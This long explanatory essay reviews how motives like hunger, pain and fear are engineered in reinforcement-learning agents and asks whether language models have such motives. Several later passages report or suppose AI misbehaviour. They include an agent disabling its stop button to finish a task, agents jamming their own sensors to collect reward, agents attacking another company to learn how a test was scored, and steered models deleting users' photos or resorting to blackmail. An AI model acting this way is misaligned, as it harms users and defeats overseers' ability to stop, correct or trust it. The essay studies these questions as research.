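In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) considers rewarding a simulated animal for each surviving offspring, but rejects this because the reward would be too rare to learn from. The animal has to do many unrewarded things before its first reward, and it is unlikely to do them all by chance. For example, if it needed five actions in the right order and had a one in ten chance of choosing each one correctly, it would succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts.

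Bailey also objects to choosing reward functions by a fixed score, as Singh and colleagues did, because whoever chooses the score still decides what the agents should do, and that choice may not suit a world that changes. His agents live in a simulated ecosystem, where they eat plants and sometimes each other and need a partner to reproduce. Each agent inherits from its mother a set of weights for different kinds of reward and an expectation of how much of each kind it will get over time. When it becomes a parent, it revises both based on its own experience and passes on the new versions.

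Bailey reports that the population was initially rewarded for a behaviour that turned out to be harmful, and gave it up. It also did more of what was beneficial and responded appropriately to new objects. The mayflies on the road are in the same situation, except that a mayfly can't pass on anything she has learned about asphalt. An animal's experience doesn't rewrite the genes it passes on, so Bailey's method is better evidence of what engineers could do than of how animal motives evolve.

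Other researchers still design general-purpose rewards by hand. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews several of these and the ways they fail. One is empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next. An agent in the middle of an open grid can move to any of four squares, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence. It has none in a spot where every action has the same result. Rewarding empowerment keeps an agent out of such traps, but the agent may settle in a small area with plenty of options and never explore the rest of the world.

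Belikov proposes putting agents with rewards like this into a world with limited resources, where they couldn't stay in one comfortable place for long. He has not yet run the experiment. Singh and colleagues' bird had a similar arrangement on a small scale, earning most of its reward by exploring and a little from each worm.

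## How can a machine be given pain, hunger or fear?

Engineers can also write a machine's motives by hand, without search or evolution. They choose which quantities have to stay within a range and fit sensors to measure them. They then turn any departure from the range into a signal, and the machine learns which actions change that signal.

Imagine a rover that operates somewhere cold. Its battery works best at 80% charge and its electronics at 20 °C. These target values are called set points. The rover has a charge gauge and a thermometer, and its engineer measures the gaps from the set points in units of 10 percentage points of charge and 5 °C. With these units, being 5 °C too cold counts as much as being 10 percentage points short of charge. At 40% charge and 20 °C, the rover has an energy gap of 4 and a temperature gap of 0.

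### Hunger as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine such gaps into one number, the drive:

D = (|energy gap|ⁿ + |temperature gap|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

reward = D before − D after

If n and m are both 1, D is just the sum of the gaps, and a unit of charge is always worth 1. Keramati and Gutkin get more lifelike behaviour when n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. Setting n = 4 and m = 2 keeps the arithmetic easy, since with only one gap the drive is then the square of that gap. The rover gets these rewards for taking on one unit of charge:

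| Energy gap | Temperature gap | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 0.5 |

The same amount of charge brings the rover seven times as much reward at 40% as at 70%. It brings less if the rover is also cold. In the last row, warming up by one unit would bring a reward of 6.6, so the rover should warm up before it charges. At exactly 80%, another unit of charge would bring a reward of −1.

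This reward also makes the agent cautious. With an energy gap of 4, a guaranteed unit of charge earns a reward of 7, while an even chance of two units or none earns an average of 6. This caution suits a rover that can make up a shortfall tomorrow. If the rover needed two more units to get through tonight, it should gamble, but the reward would still favor the guaranteed unit because it depends only on distance from the set points, not on the deadline.

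Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. A version in separate steps shows why. If γ is the discount factor and D₀, D₁, D₂ are the drives at successive moments, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can only raise the total by making the later drives smaller. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term vanishes. A rover that first let its energy gap grow from 4 to 6 and then charged fully would get −20 + 36 = 16, the same as if it had charged at once. With γ = 0.9, the detour gives −20 + 0.9 × 36 = 12.4, while charging at once still gives 16. The homeostatic reward is nearly a shaping reward with −D as the potential. A true shaping reward would be D₀ − γD₁, and would leave the agent's best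 behaviour unchanged. The homeostatic reward leaves out that γ, which gives the agent a reason to look after itself.

The agent can also learn to act before its internal state moves away from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals were given a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept them closer to the set point over the following day. A rover could likewise learn to charge before dusk.

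Learning from experience is dangerous if the experience can be fatal. In another simulation, untrained agents started 30 units from the set point and could move one unit either way at each step. Of 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 steps, none strayed further than 61 units. Each step away brought a small punishment, so an agent was unlikely to take many in a row before turning back. This result is reassuring only where harm builds up gradually and the agent can reverse it, unlike a rover's fall from a cliff.

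Food also takes time to digest, so an animal that waited for its drive to fall would have a credit-assignment problem at every meal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate early on what a food will do for its body, and that its reward comes from this estimate. In an experiment they simulate, thirsty animals learned to press a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. Yet when they stopped drinking depended on the total amount of water they had received by either route. The estimate also explains why saccharin is rewarding, since its taste makes the animal overestimate what it will do for the body.

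*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with neural networks to simulate feeding over long periods.

### Skin that pulls back

Most work on robot pain has started with reflexes. In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) gave a KUKA robot arm a pain signal based on touch. The controller makes the arm behave as if a spring held it at a chosen position. The pain signal changes that position, the spring's stiffness and the force of the motors.

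Their system grades pain as light, moderate or severe. According to Engadget's *German scientists are training robots to 'feel' pain* (2016), moderate pain includes strong collisions, severe pain covers anything that can damage the machine, and each grade has its own response. After severe pain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, the arm stops pushing back so that it doesn't make the damage worse. It only holds up its own weight and damps any movement.

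City University of Hong Kong (2025) announced that its researchers had built an electronic skin for robots that triggers a protective reflex under intense or lasting pressure, without waiting for a central processor. Earlier robot skins sent their signals to a processor and waited for a reply, which took longer, according to The Debrief. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin* gives the new skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. The skin turns touch into trains of pulses, somewhat as nerves do, and locates damage so that someone can replace the affected module.

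These are good copies of nociception and the withdrawal reflex. But a robot with only a reflex may pull its arm off a hot pipe and put it back a minute later, because it hasn't learned to avoid the pipe. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (2017) notes that roboticists mostly used nociceptive signals to trigger preprogrammed movements. When they did use punishment for learning, it usually had little to do with the limits of the robot's own body. The paper proposes using nociceptive signals for learning instead.

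### A separate learner for punishment

The simplest way for an agent to learn from pain is to treat it as a negative reward and add it to the agent's other rewards. Elfwing and Seymour argued for keeping rewards and punishments separate. Their algorithm, MaxPain, introduced in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), learns one set of values for each and combines them only when the agent chooses an action.

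An ordinary learner values each move by assuming that the robot will do the best thing afterwards, while MaxPain's punishment learner assumes that it will do the worst. Suppose that a robot gets −1 for falling down a stairwell and discounts each step by 10%. The ordinary learner gives moving to the square beside the stairs a value of 0, because the robot could always step back. The punishment learner gives that move a value of 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, and moving to the square before it −0.81, so the penalty extends to squares further from the stairs but shrinks with distance.

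The ordinary estimate is correct for a robot that never makes a mistake. A robot that is still learning makes many, so it needs something to keep it away from places where a mistake would do serious harm. MaxPain's punishment learner in effect learns which actions lead to the most pain, and the agent then steers away from those actions.

Elfwing and Seymour compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in a grid world and in a delayed version of the mountain car problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They report substantially better learning early on and much safer behaviour. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests that a separate punishment system could also limit the losses an agent accepts while it explores.

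Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, tested the central assumption by training simulated agents on punishments alone. The punishments spread to other places when the learner assumed the worst future action, but hardly spread when it assumed the best. They also noticed that an agent good at avoiding pain collects few examples of it, so they stored experiences in two memories, one for each learner. This improved how a simulated TurtleBot3 (a small wheeled robot) navigated mazes.

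In these designs, the two learners still develop separately. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let each one influence the other. The goal-seeking learner starts from the probabilities that the pain-avoiding learner would give to each action, then adjusts them by how much reward it expects:

probability of an action ∝ (pain-avoiding probability) × exp(η × expected reward)

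The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η controls how much the expected reward counts. Suppose expected reward favours a short route past a wall over a long clear one by 3 to 1, while the pain-avoiding learner gives the short route a probability of 20% and the long one 80%. The products are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the robot takes the short route 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 43% of the time. Without the pain-avoiding learner, it would take that route 75% of the time.

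This can go wrong early in training, when both learners have little experience but one already strongly favors certain actions. In a grid world, the goal-seeking learner settled on shortcuts so quickly that information about punishments hardly spread. Mixing in equal probabilities for all actions largely fixed the problem.

Wang and Uchibe then tested the method on the simulated TurtleBot3 in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. They compared it with two single-reward learners and their own 2024 method, averaging five runs of each. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, took the longest routes and collided most. The other single-reward learner was much safer but took roundabout routes. The 2024 method learned fastest at first, but its collisions varied more in the hardest maze. The new method learned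 slightly more slowly at first but ended with steadier safety and competitive routes. Wang and Uchibe chose the new method's settings by trying several in this study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work, so the comparison may favour the new method somewhat.

### Fear of what comes before a disaster

A deep Q-network, which learns from a store of past experiences, can learn to avoid a disaster and later forget to avoid it. Once it has learned to stay away from a cliff, falls become rarer in the store and eventually disappear, and further training can lead it back to the edge. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that a larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the network eventually has no examples of the penalty to learn from.

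They added a second network that estimates the probability F that a situation will lead to disaster within a certain number of steps, which they call the fear radius. Whenever the agent dies, the situations just before its death go into a permanent store of dangerous examples. The fear network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe ones. The agent's target for learning the value of an action then becomes

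reward + value of the next situation − λF

where λ sets the strength of the fear.

In Lipton and colleagues' simplest test, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn moves the player about 0.01 left or right, with some noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest right beside a fatal drop. They used a fear radius of 5 steps and λ = 40. At position 0.98, with a 90% estimated chance of falling, the player gets 0.98 but loses 36 (40 × 0.9) to fear. At 0.8, where the danger is negligible, it gets 0.8 and loses almost nothing.

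The ordinary network learned a good policy, then lost it and began always moving right, and it kept dying periodically. All the agents with fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Extra training on its disasters did not help the ordinary network, so the fearful agents' advantage seems to come from fearing the approach to the edge as well as the fall.

Fear has to come early enough to be useful. In another task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short fear radius, some agents became afraid only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when they could no longer save it. A radius of 20 worked better.

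The results in three Atari games were more mixed. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary network never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with fear learned to cross. In *Asteroids* the agent with fear scored more and died less often. In *Seaquest* it scored more but died about as often, perhaps because it was trading lives for points.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much fear can reduce an agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a fraction ε of its time in dangerous situations, an agent that learns the best policy under a perfectly accurate fear loses at most λε of its average reward per step. With ε = 1% and the λ of 0.5 they used for the Atari games, this limit is only 0.005. With λ = 40 it rises to 0.4, a serious loss if the agent needs to go near danger.

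These agents learned fear by dying and starting again, which no animal can do. A physical robot would need to practise in a simulator or learn from other robots' accidents, much as Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned from another monkey's fright. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this line of work with agents that estimate their fear by recalling earlier encounters.

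### How hand-written signals go wrong

A penalty can be so strong that the agent stops trying. Suppose a beginner in the TurtleBot mazes reaches the goal one time in ten and has 0.8 collisions per attempt. With the penalty of 0.5, an attempt is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average, slightly better than standing still. With a penalty of 5, an attempt is worth −3.5. A skilled robot that always reached the goal, with 0.2 collisions per attempt, would still gain 4, but the beginner would learn to stand still before it became skilled.

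An agent like this can look very safe because its collisions fall to zero, but it also stops reaching the goal, which is the warning sign. Similarly, the patient in Mahajan and colleagues' model avoids the painful movements that would show that the injury has healed. Aotani (青谷) reports an overcautious agent of this kind in *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning considering reward and punishment"). A standard learner weighted safety so heavily that it failed to learn a pushing task, while one with separate values for reward and punishment learned the task and was just as safe. Phasing in fear, as Lipton and colleagues did, gives an agent time to discover what it could gain.

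If the penalty for a disaster is too small, the agent may get more total reward from the disaster than from reaching its goal. Suppose it gets 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 at every step and loses 1 for falling into lava, which ends the episode. If the goal is 30 steps away, reaching it gives a total of 1 − 3 = −2. If the lava is 2 steps away, walking into it gives −0.2 − 1 = −1.2, so an agent that maximizes total reward will walk into the lava. Its episodes get shorter, and someone who doesn't check how they end could mistake this for progress.

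The penalty in this example has to be more than 1.8, but a much larger one might stop the agent from exploring. In a new environment, the engineer knows neither limit. *ROSARL* (2023) therefore proposes that the agent estimate the necessary penalty as it learns, and apply the current estimate each time it enters an unsafe state. Its tests include robots that have to steer around hazards and a grid with lava.

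Some agents can also interfere with their own sensors. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, discusses a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it registers no mess. It might avoid looking at messy rooms or switch off its camera. The rover could do something similar. At 40% charge, it would earn a total reward of 16 by driving to the charger and filling up to 80%. If it could jam its gauge at 80%, it would get the same 16 immediately, while its battery kept draining.

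The jammed gauge gives the same readings as success, so an engineer would notice the fault only by comparing them with something else, such as the current the motors have drawn. The main remedies are to make that comparison, put the gauge out of the rover's reach, and treat a missing signal as an injury. The homeostatic reward does at least prevent a rover from gaining by draining its battery in order to refill it. Raising the drive from 0 to 16 gives a reward of −16, and returning it to 0 a step later gives only 14.4 after discounting.

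### Is a penalty a motive?

Some theorists would say that the rover's drive isn't a motive, because nothing matters to the rover. Enactive theorists, who see the mind as growing out of how living things maintain themselves, say that sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart without it. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed building soft, vulnerable robots that must regulate their own condition, so that they would have something at stake.

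Kiefer thinks that even a well-designed homeostatic reward is only half of what is needed, because desires also have to start action from within. In living things, larger movements grow out of restless activity at smaller scales, whereas a digital computer suppresses small fluctuations so that it can carry out explicit code. He therefore thinks that a simulated agent starts no action of its own, however lifelike its reward function, and that this lack of motivation predicts failures like the cleaning robot's.

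Abel and colleagues criticised reinforcement learning for focusing far more on environments than on agents, treating learning as a search for a final solution, and reducing every goal to a single number. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) also object that engineers supply an artificial agent's reward. They argue that an animal's rewards come from its set points, which derive from evolution and ultimately from the physical conditions that let life maintain itself.

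They also argue that drives are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose a blackbird must keep its average risk of death over some period at or below 1%. The lawn offers 30 worms at a 2% risk, and the hedge offers 10 worms at no risk. The lawn alone breaks the limit, so the hedge is better. Spending half its time on each is best, because it brings 20 worms at a 1% risk. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the reward for splitting its time would be the average of the rewards for the lawn and the hedge, which can't be higher than both.

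The argument is valid for an agent with such a limit, but Hamidi and Deacon don't show that animals have one. They accept that a single reward can depend on the animal's condition, and such a reward was enough to solve McNamara and Houston's problem of the bird at dusk. Engineers can also build such a limit into a machine, so it doesn't distinguish living things from machines.

The functional reply to all of these critics is that a state is a motive if it functions as one. Seymour, in *Pain*, describes the core function of pain as directing behaviour away from harm in the short and long term, and explains it with a reinforcement learning model. A signal in a machine can guide what the machine does now, change what it does later through learning, and be overridden when something else matters more. Such a signal would be a motive in the sense used above for hunger and fear. This doesn't settle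 whether the machine feels anything, and Kiefer too says that his argument is about motivation rather than consciousness.

The functional view seems better to me for explaining behaviour.

An animal doesn't choose its set points any more than the rover does. Living things with a great deal at stake also cheat their own signals, as rats do with saccharin and people do with drugs, so reward hacking is poor evidence that motivation is missing. Having something at stake does make a practical difference, because a rover that runs on its battery will eventually stop if it jams the gauge, whereas a simulated rover could go on collecting reward forever. But the stranded rover can't learn from this, so only an engineer, or selection among many rovers, could correct the fault.

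The robot arm and the electronic skin have reflexes rather than motives under the functional test, because nothing weighs their responses against other aims. MaxPain comes closer to a motive because it weighs expected punishment against expected reward at every choice. The homeostatic agent is the clearest case of a motive, because its behaviour still depends on its internal state after learning ends, and it stops seeking the charger when its battery is full.

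The fear in Lipton and colleagues' agent is harder to classify. It changes what the agent learns, but the agent picks its actions from the learned values alone. If someone stopped the training and deleted the fear network, the agent would still avoid the cliff as before. It learned from the penalty to keep away, but it has no separate state of fear that could rise, fall or be outweighed by something else.

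## Do language models have motives of this kind?

Developers don't give language models a battery gauge or a set point for charge. If a model has anything like hunger or fear, training must have produced it without anyone designing it, so it matters a great deal what training rewards.

### What training pays for

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) In the first stage of training, a program runs the model on an enormous amount of human writing. It adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty for each word is

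loss = −ln(probability given to the word that came next)

If the text reads "the blackbird pulled up a worm", a model that gave "worm" a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61 on that word, and one that gave it 40% has a loss of 0.92. In the second stage, developers reward the model for answers that people approve of and for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

Neither stage rewards the model for persisting. The loss on "worm" is the same whether the developers keep the model for ten years or delete it the same day. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated world, by contrast, agents with little energy tended to die before reproducing, so a liking for food became more common.

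In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) concludes from this difference that survival drives do not arise by default. He argues that evolution works on whole organisms, each at the end of an unbroken chain of copying, so everything else an organism does depends on staying alive. Developers select parameters, network designs and training methods by how well they perform tasks. A model can run only when someone needs it, and many copies can share what each has learned, so its usefulness doesn't depend on any one copy lasting. Drexler compares this to the breeding of domestic animals such as dairy cattle, which produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to look after them.

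*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, also discusses domestication. It responds to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry separates two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to a self, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. He adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works.

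That last step is weaker than the rest. A blackbird that can never breed also gains no evolutionary benefit from eating, yet it gets just as hungry as one that can. An agent's current wants depend on the mechanisms it already has, whether or not selection still acts on them. The argument is therefore best read as a claim about history: no ancestor of today's models had to survive to leave copies, so there is no reason to expect the models to have inherited an urge to survive. Boudry accepts that such urges could evolve in AI systems that copied themselves in the wild, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems.

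### Two other routes to survival

A model that imitates people could still learn to act as if it wanted to survive. Human writing is full of characters who run from danger, beg for their lives and hoard food, and a model that predicts such writing well has to predict what they will do. Drexler accepts this, but expects patterns learned this way to depend on context and to be easier to change than an animal's drives.

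Survival can also be a means to an assigned task. Suppose an AI agent has to finish a report and would succeed 90% of the time if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that an operator will press its stop button first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Disabling the button would raise this to 90%. An agent whose only goal was to finish the report would therefore disable the button, even if it had no fear of being switched off.

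Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made this kind of argument well known. They expected agents with very different goals to try to keep running and gain resources, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. Drexler points out that this applies only to systems that act on a final goal, and that a system can reason about a goal without adopting it. This limit offers less protection once people give models long tasks and the tools to carry them out, because the model then has a goal for as long as the task lasts.

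Training could also lead an agent to value something that was at first only a means to completing its tasks. In the blackbird example, the fence post gained value because it led to the lawn, although the bird had never eaten at the post. Similarly, if thousands of training tasks failed whenever an agent ran out of time or crashed its own program, the agent could learn to value staying in operation. It might keep valuing this for a while in tasks where it no longer helped.

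### Does evolution predict what training will do?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that training will produce AI with aims its developers did not intend. They compare this to evolution, which selected for fitness but produced creatures that want other things, as human contraception shows. Training adjusts a model according to its behaviour, and many different aims can lead to the same behaviour in the situations that training covers. The differences appear when the AI has options it never had in training.

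This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though the reward in training was correct. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed it with a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, often without collecting it. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles differs because its reward was wrong.

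Critics of the comparison with evolution make three main replies.

First, training adjusts the network directly, whereas selection could change brains only through genes, by keeping or removing whole animals. Training calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then changes all the parameters at once. Drexler adds that even a poor intermediate version of a network contributes information to the next version, whereas an organism that fails to breed contributes nothing. This is a good reason to expect training to fit behaviour to reward more closely than selection fitted it to fitness. But direct adjustment doesn't determine which of two aims the network acquires if both lead to the same behaviour during training. Langosco and colleagues also trained their agent this way, and it still learned to move to the right.

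The second reply is that developers can test a model in unusual situations, examine its internal activity and train it again, whereas natural selection couldn't adjust human desires within a year of the invention of contraceptives. How much this helps depends on whether the fault shows up in the tests. Boudry concedes that developers may increasingly have to select models by their outward behaviour, as breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

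The third reply, which the AI researcher Quintin Pope has made at length, is that training a network resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. Genes build a brain with certain rewards, and a person's values develop later, as the person learns from those rewards and from other people. On this view, the useful question is whether people come to value what they were rewarded for, and they often do.

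Singh and colleagues' framework, in which a designer chooses the reward function and an agent learns from it, covers both evolution and language model training. But a company that trains a language model chooses the rewards by judgement and testing instead of over millions of generations. The comparison with evolution therefore provides little evidence about how closely a model will follow its rewards, though it does illustrate what can happen when those rewards only stand in for what the designer wants.

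Another difference favours the critics. None of our ancestors had a concept of fitness, whereas the aims developers have in mind, such as being helpful and honest, appear throughout the text a model learns from. A model could represent these aims and act on them far more easily than a blackbird could act on fitness, though this doesn't show that it does.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, models should become more skilled at pursuing unintended aims as they become more capable, and training away one symptom should leave the aim in place for other situations. If their critics are right, most failures should be tied to particular contexts and rewards, and correcting a failure in one context should usually correct it in similar ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents whose attack on another company seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how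 a test's scoring worked. This fits both views, because an agent that learned from scores may have come to care about scores in general, or it may have a habit specific to tests.

Part of the disagreement is also about wording. In the online discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one participant suggests that sceptics could state their claim more clearly by saying that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or a surrounding program tries to give them some. The participant agrees with that claim but denies that it counts against the earlier argument, which was about systems able to carry out long tasks.

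### Points against pain

Researchers have tested for motives more directly by adapting the trade-off experiments used on hermit crabs. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models that they were playing a game in which the goal was to score as many points as possible. Choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In some versions, choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", with its intensity given as a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model answered each version 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine chose 3 every time.

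With the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was low and mostly gave up the point once the pain passed a threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06, so odds of 20 to 1 would fall to 1.2 to 1 after one more unit and about 1 to 14 after two. The small model LLaMA 3.1-8b hardly responded, with a multiplier of 0.90. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

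Some answers were odd. Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", but only 8% of the time when it was "excruciating". In a second experiment, choosing 2 brought pleasure instead. GPT-4o gave up points when the pleasure was high enough on the numerical scale, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points.

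These models are old, but the result is still hard to interpret for the same reason. The crabs in Elwood's experiments received real shocks, while the models were given a sentence about pain that nothing in the experiment made true. Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some language models may have a detailed model of how strongly such feelings motivate. Novelists also use such a model to decide when a character would give in.

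Two later studies built on this design. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) looked for trade-offs that don't depend on the words "pain" and "pleasure", and *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reused the original prompts to trace how the choice arises inside a single model.

### A pain signal inside the network

A model with something like pain should have an internal state that varies with harm and changes what the model does. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for such a state in 25 models whose parameters are public. They recorded each network's activity, a long list of numbers, while it processed sentences about pain and sentences about similar things such as fear or a non-painful touch. They averaged the activity for each group of sentences and took the difference between the two averages as a "pain direction". They could then measure how far a model's activity pointed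 in that direction, or add the direction to that activity while the model ran, which is called steering.

The pain direction responded more when a user insulted or gaslit the model than when the user was suffering. On average, harm aimed at the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above that model's mean over all the test conversations, and user suffering scored 0.60 below it. Threats to shut the model down scored 0.70 on a separate fear direction and 0.23 on the pain direction.

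Tagliabue and colleagues then gave steered models a choice of buttons. They had first trained the models not to deny having feelings, because otherwise the models deflected. When steered with the pain direction, the models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's parameters or their own in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when they got nothing in return.

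An animal in pain usually tries to make the pain stop, as the crabs did when they left their shells. These models pressed harmful buttons with no promise of relief, including some that would have destroyed the model itself. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction seems to disrupt harm avoidance more than it drives the model to escape. Pain can also disrupt people's judgement, so the effect has something in common with pain, but it lacks the drive to escape, which matters most for survival.

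Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found a similar effect on behaviour. The model Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials when steered towards pain, but in at most 29% when steered towards sadness. Yet when Ferrara asked the model what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, although a simple classifier reading the network's activity could distinguish pain from sadness at least 98% of the time.

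So a model's statement that it has such a state, or that it doesn't, is a poor guide to whether it does. This supports the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, since developers can detect states that a model doesn't report, but only if they know which state to look for. Ferrara also disputes that the direction is mainly about harm to the model. The measurements fit that description in some early and middle layers but contradict it in the late ones.

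### Preferences between tasks and conversations

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three other attempts to find states like pleasure and displeasure in language models. In one, Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of past conversations and asked which had made them happier. The models answered fairly consistently, and more capable models did so more consistently. Models also tended to use a button that ended the conversation more often in the kinds of conversation they rated badly, though this link was much stronger in some models than in others.

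Williams suggests another reason a model might press the button to end a conversation. It may have learned that some requests are inappropriate, and that judgement could make it both press the button and give the conversation a low rating. The study can't rule this out because it didn't change the model's internal state while keeping the conversation the same.

In another study, Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze with good and bad tiles. They found an internal direction that varied with success in the maze and also in unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Pushing the model towards the bad end of this direction made it doubt its answers, retrace its reasoning and refuse more requests. Williams thinks this state may only track how well the model is doing at its task, just as a chess player can know that a game is going badly without feeling bad. In reinforcement learning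 terms, it resembles a value function more than pain.

The third study, by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model along some of them changed its behaviour. For example, increasing "desperation" made it more likely to resort to blackmail. But the model used the same representations for its own apparent emotions as for those of the user or a character in a story. We would expect this of a system that predicts how speakers behave, and Williams treats it as evidence against the idea that these are the model's own feelings.

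The best evidence for an internal scale of preference comes from Gilg and colleagues. They found a direction that tracked how much a model preferred each of two tasks, and steering along it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. This is close to the common currency that Sripada argues humans have. The effect appeared in Gemma-3-27B but not in a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it is at most one part of how the model chooses.

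### Worlds where agents must find energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used language models to control simulated agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gained 50 from food and died if it ran out of energy. The prompt contained these rules and a list of possible actions, which included sharing energy, reproducing and killing another agent to take its energy, but it contained no instruction to survive.

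In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Killing the other agent could at best double an agent's remaining time. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, two Gemini models attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

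Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. They don't give the number of trials, but every percentage in their results is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six without the extra sentence and once out of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. Even if the effect is real, its meaning is unclear. An agent that valued its life might attack less after learning that it was only in a game, but so might a model that was continuing a story, because the extra sentence changes the story.

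In another test, the prompt told an agent to fetch treasure to the north. On a safe route, seven of the eight models obeyed every time. When the only route led through poison that would kill the agent "soon", GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time. These results fit poorly with the idea that a survival instinct strengthens with capability. The agents that turned back also may not have been trying to survive for its own sake. An agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure, so turning back could be a cautious way of following the instruction.

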